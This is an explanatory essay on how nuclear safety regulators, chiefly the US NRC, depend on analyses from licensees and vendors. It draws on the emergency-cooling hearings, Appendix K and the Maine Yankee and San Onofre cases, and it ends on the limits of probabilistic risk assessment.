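# Information Asymmetry Between Safety Regulators and Technology Developers, and the Reliance on Company Analyses

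## How safety regulators depend on the companies they regulate

Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft, medicines and other complex technologies produce little of the evidence they use to make decisions. The company designs the product, runs the tests, does the calculations and keeps the records. The regulator reviews what the company submits and checks part of it. The company may therefore know things about the product's safety that the regulator does not. Economists call this an information asymmetry, which exists whenever one side of a transaction knows more than the other about the goods or about its own conduct. The usual example is the seller of a used car.

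Much of this dependence is unavoidable. A regulator would need its own engineering department for every site to know each plant as well as its owner does. Since 2023, several governments have also set up bodies to test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. It is an open question how far the experience of older regulators applies to these new bodies. Civil nuclear power in the United States illustrates the older arrangement well because its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), publishes its procedures in unusual detail.

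### One claim, from vendor to regulator

Every owner of a large US power reactor has to show that if a main cooling pipe breaks, emergency pumps will get water to the core fast enough to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), the limit in federal rules. If an owner wants to run the reactor at 15 percent more power, someone has to show that the tubes would still stay below that limit, because the fuel would give off more heat after shutdown.

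The vendor, meaning the company that designed the reactor or supplies its fuel, usually does the calculation. It owns the computer code and often the experimental data its engineers used to adjust the code. In many cases the NRC approved the method years earlier. The vendor described it in a "topical report", NRC staff reviewed that report once, and from then on any plant owner could cite the approval. This generic approval saves a great deal of repeated work, but the reviewer of a later application mostly checks whether the plant fits the conditions of the approval and seldom re-examines the method itself. A mistake in an approved method can therefore affect every plant that uses it.

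The plant owner, or licensee, buys the analysis and is responsible for it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Nuclear Regulator's Role in Assessing Licensee Oversight* (2011), a guide by senior regulators from nine countries, says the licensee should remain an "intelligent customer", able to judge what it buys, and the "design authority", which understands why the plant is safe. The guide also notes that vendors like to keep design information proprietary and that licensees have lost experienced staff. A vendor may therefore know more about the plant than the licensee does, and an NRC reviewer who puts a question to the licensee may not be asking the best-informed party.

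The licensee then applies to the NRC for an amendment to its licence. The agency describes the procedure in *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), its account to other governments under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. NRC staff review the data and accident analyses the licensee submitted, aim to finish within 12 months for a power increase of this size, and write a safety evaluation. If they approve, inspectors later check the modified equipment and the operators' readiness. By August 2022 the agency had approved 172 power increases of all sizes.

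Some applications also go to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing body of experts separate from the NRC staff. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, a rule published in November 2026 would limit the committee to reviews that the NRC considers required by statute and end the automatic referral of licence renewals to it.

Many changes to nuclear plants go ahead without prior review by the regulator, and the company initially decides which ones. Under 10 CFR 50.59 (section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), a licensee may alter its plant or procedures without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless the change meets one of eight criteria. These include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident and a departure from the evaluation method used in the safety analysis.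 The licensee's own engineers apply the criteria, document the answer, and report the change. NRC inspectors may examine it later.

US law requires applicants for nuclear licences to prove their case. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must determine that an applicant is equipped to observe the safety standards and agrees to supply the technical information the Commission considers necessary before it issues a licence. The NRC's hearing rules have also long placed the burden of proof on the applicant. One reason is that only the licensee controls the plant and can repair it. The other is that the company can answer questions about the plant more easily than the regulator can. If the regulator had to prove danger, the company would benefit from any question it left unexamined. Because the applicant bears the burden, an unanswered question delays the licence,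 which gives the company a reason to find the answer.

An October 2026 rule on new reactors keeps to this principle. Applicants may now reuse test data from reactors sponsored by the Departments of Energy and Defense. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* explains that applicants must still show compliance and identify every difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

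Once the plant has its licence, a lack of information becomes a bigger problem for the regulator than for the company. The reactor runs unless someone finds a reason to stop it, and in enforcement proceedings the NRC has to prove a violation by a preponderance of the evidence.

### Four ways to check a claim

The weakest check is to read the company's submission. A reviewer can spot a missing section, conflicting numbers or a result that looks physically odd, and can send written questions, but a coherent analysis based on a wrong input will pass. Experienced reviewers notice more, and the NRC is losing them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported above-normal attrition in October 2026, along with a White House budget plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell had told Congress in May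 that the agency was losing its "very senior, most experienced folks".

An audit examines the calculation files, test logs and purchase records behind the submission. The auditor checks whether the numbers in the report match those in the files and whether a second engineer signed the calculations. The NRC also audits vendors. In *Checking the Links in the Nuclear Supply Chain*, Anderson describes inspectors who visit suppliers' factories and also watch plant staff audit those suppliers. Company employees write the records that auditors examine, so an audit can expose careless record-keeping much more easily than careful falsification.

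In a confirmatory calculation, the regulator, or a laboratory working for it, repeats the company's analysis with its own model. For a broken pipe, it simulates the escape of steam and water and the heating of the fuel, then compares the peak temperature with the vendor's result. A large difference suggests an error in one team's code, equations or modeling choices. But the second team normally takes the plant's dimensions, pump performance and material properties from the licensee, so an error in those inputs enters both calculations and the comparison doesn't reveal it. The work also takes specialists and time, so a regulator can do it for only a small share of the analyses it receives.

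Testing the equipment is the strongest check, because the result does not depend on anyone's description of it. If the analysis assumes a certain flow from a pump, running the pump shows whether it delivers that flow. The licensee's technicians run such tests, and NRC inspectors watch some of them. The NRC has itself led security drills, in which a mock attack force tries to get into the plant. The commissioners voted in April 2026 to phase out NRC-led drills by 2028, after which licensees will lead them and the NRC will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Some claims can't be tested directly. A working reactor's main pipe can't be broken for a test, so the claim about fuel temperature rests on calculation, supported by tests of single pumps and valves and of scale models.

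Most of the NRC's auditing and watching happens through inspection. Two resident inspectors work full time at each operating plant, where they walk through the equipment rooms, observe the control room and follow up problems. Specialists from regional offices visit for particular subjects. All of them work by sample. In fire protection, for instance, the yearly sample has been 16 to 24 plant areas, and in NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) the agency's staff proposed 12 to 20. The same paper sets out the hours of direct inspection that a typical two-reactor site receives in a year:

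| Inspection area | Hours a year before the changes | Hours a year as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem handling, performance indicators, event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

At a site that employs hundreds of people, two thousand hours is roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. The figures understate the NRC's effort because they leave out preparation, report writing and the extra inspections that follow problems, but they still give the right sense of scale.

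According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), part of the reduction dates from 2025, when the staff began telling inspectors to complete the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of a number between the minimum and the maximum. The Commission approved most of the remaining proposals on 25 March 2026. The staff had proposed replacing a programme that averaged 280 hours a year with a yearly engineering inspection of 175 hours, but in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) the commissioners ordered that inspection every three years. Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* puts the result at about 58 hours a year, roughly a fifth of the old average.

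The NRC has a case for inspecting less. Its staff found that the yearly number of "precursors", events or equipment faults that raised the risk of core damage, had fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years, and that emergency shutdowns since 2020 were running at about half the rate of the early 2000s. The staff also listed drawbacks, including that "some latent issues may be missed" without large teams and deep study of the design. That concern deserves more weight for engineering than for, say, radiation protection, because counts of shutdowns and precursors include only problems that have shown themselves or that somebody has found. A wrong assumption in an accident analysis causes no shutdown and may go unnoticed for decades, and engineering inspections exist largely to find that sort of flaw.

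Plants miss some problems. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026), an unnamed NRC employee said inspectors had found "stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant for safety. An agency employee has an interest in showing that inspections are useful, but the staff paper also counts hundreds of findings that inspectors made themselves.

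### What the company has to disclose

The NRC cannot check most of the information it receives, so three main sets of legal rules are meant to make the unchecked part trustworthy.

Under 10 CFR 50.9, everything that a licensee gives to the NRC, and every record that it has to keep, must be complete and accurate in all material respects. When the licensee identifies information as having a significant implication for public health and safety, it must also tell the agency within two working days. This second duty applies only if the company has recognised the information's significance, so engineers who don't see the importance of an odd test result have nothing to report under it.

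Part 21 of the same title, which covers defects, applies to vendors as well as licensees. A company that discovers a departure from specification in a safety-related part or service must evaluate whether the departure could create a substantial safety hazard and, if so, notify the NRC. A supplier that cannot make the evaluation must pass the information to its customers. This is one of the few ways the NRC gets information directly from vendors rather than through the plant owner.

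Appendix B to Part 50 sets 18 quality-assurance criteria for how the work is done, including design control, purchasing, test records, corrective action and audits. Someone other than the original designer must verify a design, though the verifier may belong to the same organisation. When NRC staff accept a vendor's calculation without repeating it, they are largely trusting that this internal check took place.

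Licensees must also report events to the NRC. They must notify it within an hour of declaring an emergency and file a written report on many lesser events within 60 days. The details of all these duties may change, because the NRC proposed a 553-page rewrite of its reactor-licensing rules in July 2026. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called it perhaps the most consequential rewrite in a generation.

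A duty to disclose is effective only if companies expect to be penalized for breaking it. The NRC can fine a licensee or suspend its licence. For 2022 to 2024, its table of significant enforcement actions for operating power reactors lists 30 notices of violation, but no fines or orders. This could reflect good compliance or a lenient regulator, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which, because they exclude undetected violations.

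### Four gaps in a regulator's knowledge

"The regulator did not know" can mean several things, which call for different remedies. The claim about the broken pipe can be wrong in each of these ways.

**Hidden facts** concern the state of the plant and are known to people there but not to the regulator. For example, a pump may deliver less water than the analysis assumes, or a valve may have corroded. Inspection and testing can reveal such facts. A borderline case is a problem that neither side has noticed but that the company could find by looking, as at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where leaking acid had eaten a cavity into the reactor's lid by 2002. The company still has most of the practical advantage in such cases, because it controls access to the plant and has the staff to inspect it.

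**Hidden conduct** concerns how carefully people do their work. A regulator who reads in a log that a technician tested a valve cannot tell whether he did it carefully, or at all. Economists call this moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when someone else cannot observe the effort. Resident inspectors help because they are on site on ordinary days and hear about problems, and workers who come forward help too. The NRC receives about 300 allegations a year, some 70 percent of them from current or former employees of licensees and their contractors, and substantiates about a fifth. It encourages workers to go to their employer first, so these are presumably concerns that the employer did not resolve or that workers did not trust it to handle.

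A regulator can have a company's full analysis without knowing the reasoning behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may hold a vendor's full report on fuel temperature and still not know why the engineers chose one heat-transfer formula over another, which alternatives they tried first, or which assumption they all considered shaky. More documents help little, because much of this reasoning was never written down. Asking good questions helps, as does having a second team redo the calculation, since that team faces the same choices and learns which ones most affect the result. The gap takes another form in aircraft certification, where the manufacturer's own employees make some of the findings on the regulator's behalf.

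**Shared ignorance** means that nobody knows, so strictly speaking there is no asymmetry. A duty of disclosure can't help because the company has nothing to disclose. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives examples from new construction, including novel structural materials that pose problems nobody has fully analysed and design features that neither licensees nor regulators have experience with. The remedies are research, wide safety margins and caution about scale. The NRC does part of its research through more than 100 agreements with partners in over 30 countries.

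One way to tell the gaps apart after an accident is to ask whether the regulator would have acted differently if it had had all the company's files and time to read them. If so, the asymmetry did harm. If the files contained no warning, either the company was also unaware of the danger or the problem lay in unrecorded conduct.

### When the regulator knows and does not act

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the interests of the industry it oversees, whether through political pressure, career ties or a habit of seeing things the industry's way. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2012 that Japan's nuclear regulator and the operator of the Fukushima plant had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electric power there, but that the regulator had not made the company act before the 2011 accident. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of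 the NRC, pointed to the same history in her interview with Nilsen, who describes years of collusion between government and utility, including "self-inspections" that overlooked safety problems. More data would not have solved this problem, because the regulator already had the information it needed about the tsunami risk.

Regulatory capture and information asymmetry are separate problems, but remedies for one can worsen the other. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Mutual Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies and License Holders* (2024) draws on nearly 50 interviews with senior practitioners in 13 countries and recommends a co-operative relationship of respect, openness and trust. This is sensible advice for an agency that wants engineers to volunteer their doubts. But it comes from regulators and licensees describing their own dealings, and a close relationship that encourages people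 to talk can also make an inspector slow to press a point.

An agency may also know of a danger and want to act but lack the legal power. American states are in this position with the reactors on their territory. Under NRC policy, state officials may observe and assist in federal inspections but may not carry out their own radiological safety inspections, and the NRC keeps authority over the reactor's licence. A state engineer who sees a cracked weld during a federal inspection has the same information as the federal inspector, but can only report it to the NRC.

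## When the supplier's calculation is wrong

Engineers use a computer program called an accident code to calculate whether a reactor's fuel will stay below 2,200°F after a pipe break. To judge the result, a regulator has to evaluate the program, the data that went into it and the choices its users made. Even honest reviewers can miss an error in any of these for years.

### How an accident code reaches its answer

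When a large pipe breaks in a pressurized-water reactor, water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure turns to steam and rushes out. The chain reaction stops within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, about 6 percent of full power just after shutdown (about 200 megawatts in a large reactor) and still more than 1 percent an hour later. Tanks and pumps push cold water in, and engineers need to know how hot the cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel, will get before the water covers it again. Very hot cladding reacts with steam, which releases more heat, produces hydrogen and leaves the metal brittle.

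The user first describes the plant to the code: pipe sizes, water volumes, reactor power, pump flows. The code divides the plant into boxes, called nodes, and treats the steam and water in each box as uniform. It then moves forward in small steps of time and works out at each step how much mass, momentum and energy passes between neighbouring boxes. For a piece of cladding the energy balance looks roughly like this:

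C × dT/dt = Q(decay) + Q(reaction) − h × A × (T − T(coolant))

Here T is the temperature of the cladding, C its heat capacity and A its surface area. The two Q terms are the heat from radioactive decay and from the reaction with steam. The last term is the heat the coolant carries away. It depends on the heat-transfer coefficient h, which measures how readily heat passes from the cladding into the coolant.

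Most of the doubtful judgments are about the value of h, which changes enormously depending on whether the metal touches water, a film of steam or steam carrying droplets. Nobody can derive it from basic physics for tens of thousands of fuel rods in a violent boiling flow. Engineers therefore heat dummy rods electrically in a test rig, measure how fast they cool, and fit a formula to the results. This formula, called a correlation, is reliable only within the range of pressures, flows and temperatures tested.

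A small error in h can cause a large error in the predicted peak temperature. Suppose a code predicts a peak of 1,800°F in steam at 300°F, a difference of 1,500°F. When heat in and heat out roughly balance, this difference is proportional to 1/h. If the true h is a quarter lower than the correlation gives, the difference becomes 2,000°F and the peak 2,300°F, which is above the legal limit even before the extra heat from the steam reaction is added. A reviewer who reads only the submitted result sees a peak of 1,800°F, comfortably below the limit.

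Other assumptions are just as easy to miss, and because of them two competent engineers can run the same code on the same plant and get different temperatures. A user who draws the nodes too large averages a dry spot with a wet one. Time steps that are too long can skip over a brief peak. The worst break is often smaller than the biggest one, so a user who tries too few sizes may never simulate it.

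The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* sets the legal test for the result. Besides the 2,200°F limit, steam may not oxidize more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the hydrogen produced may not exceed 1 percent of what would be released if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool. Companies must report errors they find in an approved model, and must do so within 30 days if the errors shift the peak temperature by more than 50°F. They add up the sizes of the shifts regardless of direction, so an error of 30°F upward and another of 30°F downward count as 60°F. This stops a company from treating two mistakes as harmless because they cancel, but it only works for mistakes that someone has discovered.

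### The emergency-cooling hearings of 1972–73

American regulators first had to confront the weakness of these codes publicly in the early 1970s. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued interim criteria for emergency cooling in June 1971. According to a court opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), the commission said it was acting on new information from changes in industry designs and from its own "semiscale" tests. These tests, run in Idaho, used a small model reactor with an electrically heated core. In several of them, the escaping steam carried the emergency water out through the break before it reached the core, which engineers had not expected. The tests showed that the codes might be missing something important, though they did not prove that a real system would fail, because the model was far smaller and simpler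 than a power reactor.

The AEC held hearings on the criteria between January 1972 and July 1973, with about six months of sessions in all. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics based in Massachusetts, used them to question AEC and vendor experts under oath. Its witness Daniel Ford later testified that the group had started with no idea that anyone inside the nuclear community shared its views. In that testimony, reprinted in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), he said he was surprised by how closely the views of staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Idaho test station matched his own.

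Ford was a party to the dispute, so stronger evidence comes from specialists paid by the government, whose employer had set its interim criteria over their objections. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, of the AEC's regulatory staff, warned in a 1971 memorandum that the codes could not define the performance of emergency cooling well enough to serve as a clear basis for licensing. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge testified about fuel rods that swell and burst when they overheat, which could block the channels the water needs. Consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others made the same complaint in a 1973 lawsuit, alleging that the AEC had ignored both its advisory committee on reactor safeguards and the heads of its own emergency-cooling research (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973).

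The vendors and the AEC's leadership answered that the models contained enough pessimistic assumptions to cover the unknowns. Nobody could settle this by experiment in 1972, because nobody had run a loss-of-coolant test on a nuclear core. Neither the vendors nor the regulator therefore knew whether the water would arrive in time, which was the central question. A narrower problem was that the AEC's decision-makers learned of doubts inside their own laboratories late or gave them little weight. Requiring vendors to disclose more would not have solved either problem.

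In April 1973, in the AEC's *Concluding Statement of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), the staff proposed cutting the temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F because of data on how zirconium becomes brittle. The commission adopted new rules that December. They kept the vendors' codes but took many of the modelling choices away from the vendors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 50* still contains these instructions, among many others:

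| Part of the calculation | What the engineer must assume |
|---|---|
| Reactor power before the break | 1.02 times the licensed power, unless better instruments justify less |
| Heat from decaying fission products | 1.2 times the 1971 industry standard for a reactor that has run forever |
| Reaction of cladding with steam | A 1962 equation, with no shortage of steam to slow the reaction |
| Emergency water injected while steam can sweep it out | All of it is lost |
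| Cladding that dries out during the first rush of steam | Efficient boiling does not resume there until the core refills |
| Refilling slower than one inch per second | Steam alone cools the fuel |
| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has happened |

The first two rows together put the heat from fission products 22 percent above the standard's value at licensed power (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224). The instruction about lost water was a response to the semiscale tests. Nobody knew how much water would get through, so engineers had to assume that none did until the sweeping-out had stopped.

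Prescribed assumptions make a regulator less dependent on the vendor's reasoning. A reviewer no longer has to work out why a vendor chose a certain decay-heat curve, because everyone uses the same one. But the AEC still needed the vendors' knowledge to set these assumptions. One of the formulas that Appendix K allows comes from a private General Electric report and another from proprietary Westinghouse testimony. The reflooding data come largely from tests that Westinghouse reported. The AEC's staff evidently examined that work critically, since the rule allows the measurements in one Westinghouse report but not the correlations Westinghouse had drawn from the tests in two others.

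A pessimistic rule can also contain an optimistic formula. In 1988 the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, restricted the Dougall-Rohsenow heat-transfer correlation because it predicts too much cooling under some conditions. Vendors could not use it under those conditions in newly approved models, but they could keep it in models approved earlier until a change or correction lowered the calculated peak temperature by at least 50°F. The NRC presumably judged that the other pessimistic assumptions left enough margin, and it may well have been right. Still, the case shows how long a doubtful formula can stay in use once a regulator has approved it.

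### The LOFT tests and the return to realistic models

Experiments on a nuclear core came at the end of the decade, at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho, a 50-megawatt reactor that its operators could deliberately drain. In the first test of a large break with nuclear heat, in December 1978, they ran the core at about half power and opened valves to imitate a severed pipe. The cladding peaked at a little under 1,000°F, far below the 2,200°F limit. Water reached and cooled the rods within the first seconds, an effect that engineers may not count under Appendix K. Later tests at higher power gave higher peaks, but still well below the limit.

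LOFT's results supported the industry's view that the prescribed calculation greatly overestimates the temperatures after a large break. They didn't show that the vendors' 1972 codes were right, because a system can perform better than a code predicts for reasons the code models incorrectly. The reactor was also much smaller than a commercial one, and its core was about half as tall. The results are most useful for checking newer codes, which engineers could run before a test and then compare with the measurements.

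In 1988 the NRC used this research to justify a second way to comply. Companies may now use a realistic model if they compare it with experiments, estimate the uncertainty in the method and the inputs, and show a "high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits. In its guidance, the agency treats 95 percent as high enough. The agency argued that Appendix K had restricted plants for no real gain in safety. A calculation based on unrealistic assumptions also gives operators a poor idea of what an accident would look like.

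The realistic option brings back some of the dependence that Appendix K had reduced. To claim 95 percent, a vendor has to decide which uncertainties to include, how wide each one is and whether they vary together. If it leaves one out, the stated range is too narrow, and the omission isn't visible in the result. Finding such an omission takes a reviewer more skill than checking that the vendor multiplied the decay heat by 1.2.

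The limits remain in dispute. Mark Leyse petitioned the NRC to tighten its cooling rules, citing experiments on bundles of overheated rods, and the agency refused in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*. In 2022, according to a later Federal Register notice, Ralph Meyer asked the agency to drop the temperature and oxidation limits altogether. Between the two petitions, the agency proposed its own replacement for the limits in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), after research showed that cladding with long service in a reactor turns brittle at less oxidation than the 17 percent limit allows. Even a perfect vendor code would not have corrected that flaw, because it was in the regulator's limit. Both the 2,200°F and the 17 percent limits were still in the regulations in July 2026.

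### Maine Yankee: an approval with conditions

At the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, water escaped through a stuck valve rather than a broken main pipe. The NRC afterwards told every licensee to improve its analysis of small breaks. Yankee Atomic Electric Company, an engineering firm acting as the Maine Yankee plant's agent, did this work for the plant. It used RELAP5YA, its own version of a computer code developed for the government.

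The NRC approved RELAP5YA for the plant in January 1989, subject to twelve conditions. Several required the licensee to justify how it had divided the core and steam generators into nodes and which options it had selected, and to show how sensitive the results were to the time step and that it had tried enough break sizes to find the worst one. Six months later the agency let the plant raise its thermal power from 2,630 to 2,700 megawatts.

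In December 1995 the Union of Concerned Scientists passed an anonymous letter about the plant to Uldis Vanags, Maine's nuclear safety adviser (Halper, *Maine Times*, 1996). According to the allegations set out in the NRC's order on the case (Federal Register, 1996), Yankee Atomic's managers knew that the emergency cooling, when evaluated with RELAP5YA, failed the legal requirements at both 2,630 and 2,700 megawatts, and misrepresentations to the NRC followed. The firm also allegedly left the heat in the steam generators out of another calculation, to hide the possibility that an accident could raise the pressure in the containment building above its design value of 55 pounds per square inch. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Federal Probe of Maine Nuclear Plant*, the letter also said the company's next request would arrive between Thanksgiving and Christmas, "when the NRC staff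 is least vigilant".

An NRC team spent four days at Yankee Atomic's headquarters reading files and interviewing employees, while two Maine state employees observed. The team found that the company had never supplied the justifications, and that the nodes and time steps in the analysis for the current fuel load differed from those the agency had reviewed in 1989. The licensee had not shown that the code would reliably calculate the peak temperature for every size of small break. On 3 January 1996 the NRC limited the plant to 2,440 megawatts, the level in its original 1972 licence and about 90 percent of its previous limit.

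The evidence about the danger is mostly reassuring. In an older analysis that used an approved method, the small-break peak temperature was only 1,348°F at 2,630 megawatts. The containment result had much less margin. The company calculated a pressure of 54.8 pounds per square inch if the building started at 2 pounds above atmospheric pressure, but the plant's licence allowed a start at 3 pounds, which would have pushed the result above the design value. However, the builders had tested the containment at 63 pounds, and Sandia Laboratories had estimated its ultimate strength to be at least 96 pounds.

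The case is more troubling for what it shows about the approval process. Some of the information the NRC lacked, including the altered nodes, was in Yankee Atomic's files. Halper (1996) reported in May that the agency's inspector general had found that Maine Yankee's engineers knew the code was faulty and did not contact the NRC. But the NRC had itself asked for the missing justifications and could have seen at any time in six years that they had not arrived. The agency's staff conceded in a lessons-learned report that its failure to spot the alleged conditions implied "possible significant weaknesses" in how it reviewed power increases, and part of that report dealt with tracking licensees' commitments. Conditions on an approval protect people only if the agency has a routine for checking that the company has met them.

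The NRC followed the order with an Independent Safety Assessment, a broad examination by a team from outside the regional office that normally oversaw the plant. According to a later NRC enforcement letter, the team was to find out whether the plant conformed to its design and licence, and how well the company examined itself. Part of the team audited Yankee Atomic's codes for other accidents, such as a broken steam line, and four outside specialists reviewed that audit in two meetings. The team judged the plant adequate for operation overall but found many deficiencies, which it traced partly to pressure to produce cheap electricity. The owners closed the plant permanently in 1997. That December the NRC listed several apparent violations and demanded that Yankee Atomic and a second firm, Duke Engineering, show why it should continue to trust their work (NRC, 1997).

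### San Onofre: a wrong velocity

At Maine Yankee, the regulator had at least reviewed the code. At the San Onofre plant in California, the design of new equipment relied on a faulty calculation and did not go through a licence review.

A steam generator is a heat exchanger in which hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils other water outside them. Southern California Edison, the licensee, hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in 2004 to make four new ones in a project that it expected to cost about $680 million. Steam and water moving past the tubes make them vibrate. Below a certain speed the vibration stays small, but above it each tube's movement feeds energy into the movement of its neighbours and the tubes start to knock together. Engineers call this fluid-elastic instability and estimate the critical speed with a formula of this kind:

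V(critical) = K × f × D × √(m × δ / (ρ × D²))

Here f is the tube's natural frequency, D its diameter, m its mass per unit length, δ its damping and ρ the density of the fluid. K is a constant fitted to experiments. A designer wants the critical speed to be well above the predicted speed of the fluid in the gaps between tubes.

Mitsubishi predicted the gap speeds with a code called FIT-III. Fluid accelerates as it passes between tubes, by an amount that depends on how the tubes are arranged. NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013) found that Mitsubishi had not properly adjusted the code's gap speeds for the triangular tube pattern used in these generators. NRC officials said at a public meeting in June 2012 that the simulation had underpredicted the speeds by a factor of three to four. With an error that large, a tube that the code put at 30 percent of its critical speed would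 actually have been at 90 to 120 percent.

During the design stage, Edison's staff questioned the FIT-III code and its results many times but eventually accepted the design. Mitsubishi hired consultants with experience of large steam generators but did not rigorously evaluate all their concerns. The NRC knew about none of this. People at both companies and outside experts knew of the weak point, but only as unresolved doubts, which engineers are much less likely to report to a regulator than an established defect.

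On 31 January 2012, an alarm showed that a tube in Unit 3 was leaking after 11 months of operation. The leak was about 75 gallons a day, half the licence limit, and the operators shut the reactor down. The release of radioactivity was tiny. But eight of the 129 tubes that technicians pressure-tested in place failed, which meant they might have burst in some accidents. More than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn against each other. In Unit 2, which had run longer, inspectors eventually found similar wear on two tubes. Edison wanted to restart Unit 2 at reduced power, but it announced the permanent closure of both reactors in June 2013, before the NRC had reached a decision.

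Edison had installed the generators under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that lets a licensee make some changes without prior approval. The company needed amendments for a few related licence items, but not for the generators as a whole. Replacing steam generators this way was normal. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had done so since 1989, and only six had replaced them through a licence amendment.

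The inspector general found that the NRC had missed a chance to examine the replacement generators more closely. In 2009 three inspectors reviewed Edison's paperwork for Unit 2 as one of 35 items in a routine inspection. Two had qualified about 14 months earlier and the third was still in training. The inspector who led the review of the generators recalled spending two or three days on them. It was roughly his second inspection of this type. The team reported no problem. When the inspector general's office compared the paperwork with the plant's safety report, it found at least 14 changes in methods of evaluation that Edison had not listed. It concluded that there was no assurance the inspectors had been right to accept the replacement without an amendment.

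The inspector general also criticized the NRC's response to the leak. The NRC's special inspection team never recorded a conclusion on whether Edison should have applied for a license amendment, and officials disagreed when the inspector general asked. The team's leader thought no amendment was necessary. The acting head of the reactor regulation office said he could not tell. A former deputy administrator of the regional office thought that Edison should have applied and that the NRC would not have approved the design. The inspector general also found that project managers were slow to review updates to plants' safety reports. Of 21 recent updates, they had reviewed five within the required 90 days and nine after more than a year.

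The agency's staff replied in March 2015 with *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). They concluded that the rule remained adequate, even for large components, and that the inspector general's findings were "tangential" to the technical cause. They argued that section 50.59 determines only who must approve a change, and that Edison had broken the separate quality-assurance rules, which require a licensee to verify its design beforehand. They nonetheless listed 17 actions covering the whole response to the event, including better training for inspectors, clearer guidance to licensees, and inspection procedures that would flag major modifications for possible review by technical experts before operation.

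The staff were right that better paperwork would not have changed the steam velocity. Edison applied the criteria to a design it believed was sound, and 14 more entries on a form would have described the same flawed generators. But this doesn't refute the former deputy administrator's point, because a licence review would have put the design in front of NRC specialists before installation. They could have asked for the velocities or calculated them with another code. The mistake was in how Mitsubishi used its code, not in the plant data, so a second code could have exposed it. It is impossible to know whether the reviewers would have done either.

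### What an honest recalculation cannot establish

All these disputes were about whether a calculation correctly described an accident that engineers had already imagined. Regulators also rely on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely a serious accident is. It starts with events such as a broken pipe or a loss of electric power. Analysts list the equipment and human actions that would have to fail before the core is damaged, give each failure a probability, multiply along each sequence and add up the results. The total is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year.

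Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, argue that nobody can verify the very low figures this produces, however able and honest the analysts are. They cite the French manufacturer Areva, which told a British regulator that its EPR reactor would suffer core damage about once in 1.6 million years. They argue that engineers deserve trust about bridges and aircraft largely because experience keeps testing their claims, which it cannot do for a claim like Areva's. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate, showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million per reactor-year takes about three million reactor-years without an accident, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. The world's 400 or so power reactors would need more than 7,000 years to accumulate them.

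Having a second team repeat the assessment does not solve this. The second team can find arithmetical slips and bad data, but it will probably share the first team's view of what can go wrong. For example, both may assume that backup systems fail independently. Suppose that each of two backup pumps fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. But if 5 percent of failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or the same maintenance error, both fail about once in 20,000 demands, or fifty times as often. Analysts do allow for common causes, but they have little data on rare ones, and their models omit any cause that nobody has thought of.

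Downer and Ramana add that serious accidents have occurred orders of magnitude more often than official assessments predicted. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors account for five damaged cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is a fair warning but a rough one, because Chernobyl's design differed greatly from Western reactors, the three Fukushima meltdowns had a single cause, and the accident rates claimed for older plants were much higher than the rate Areva claimed for a new one.

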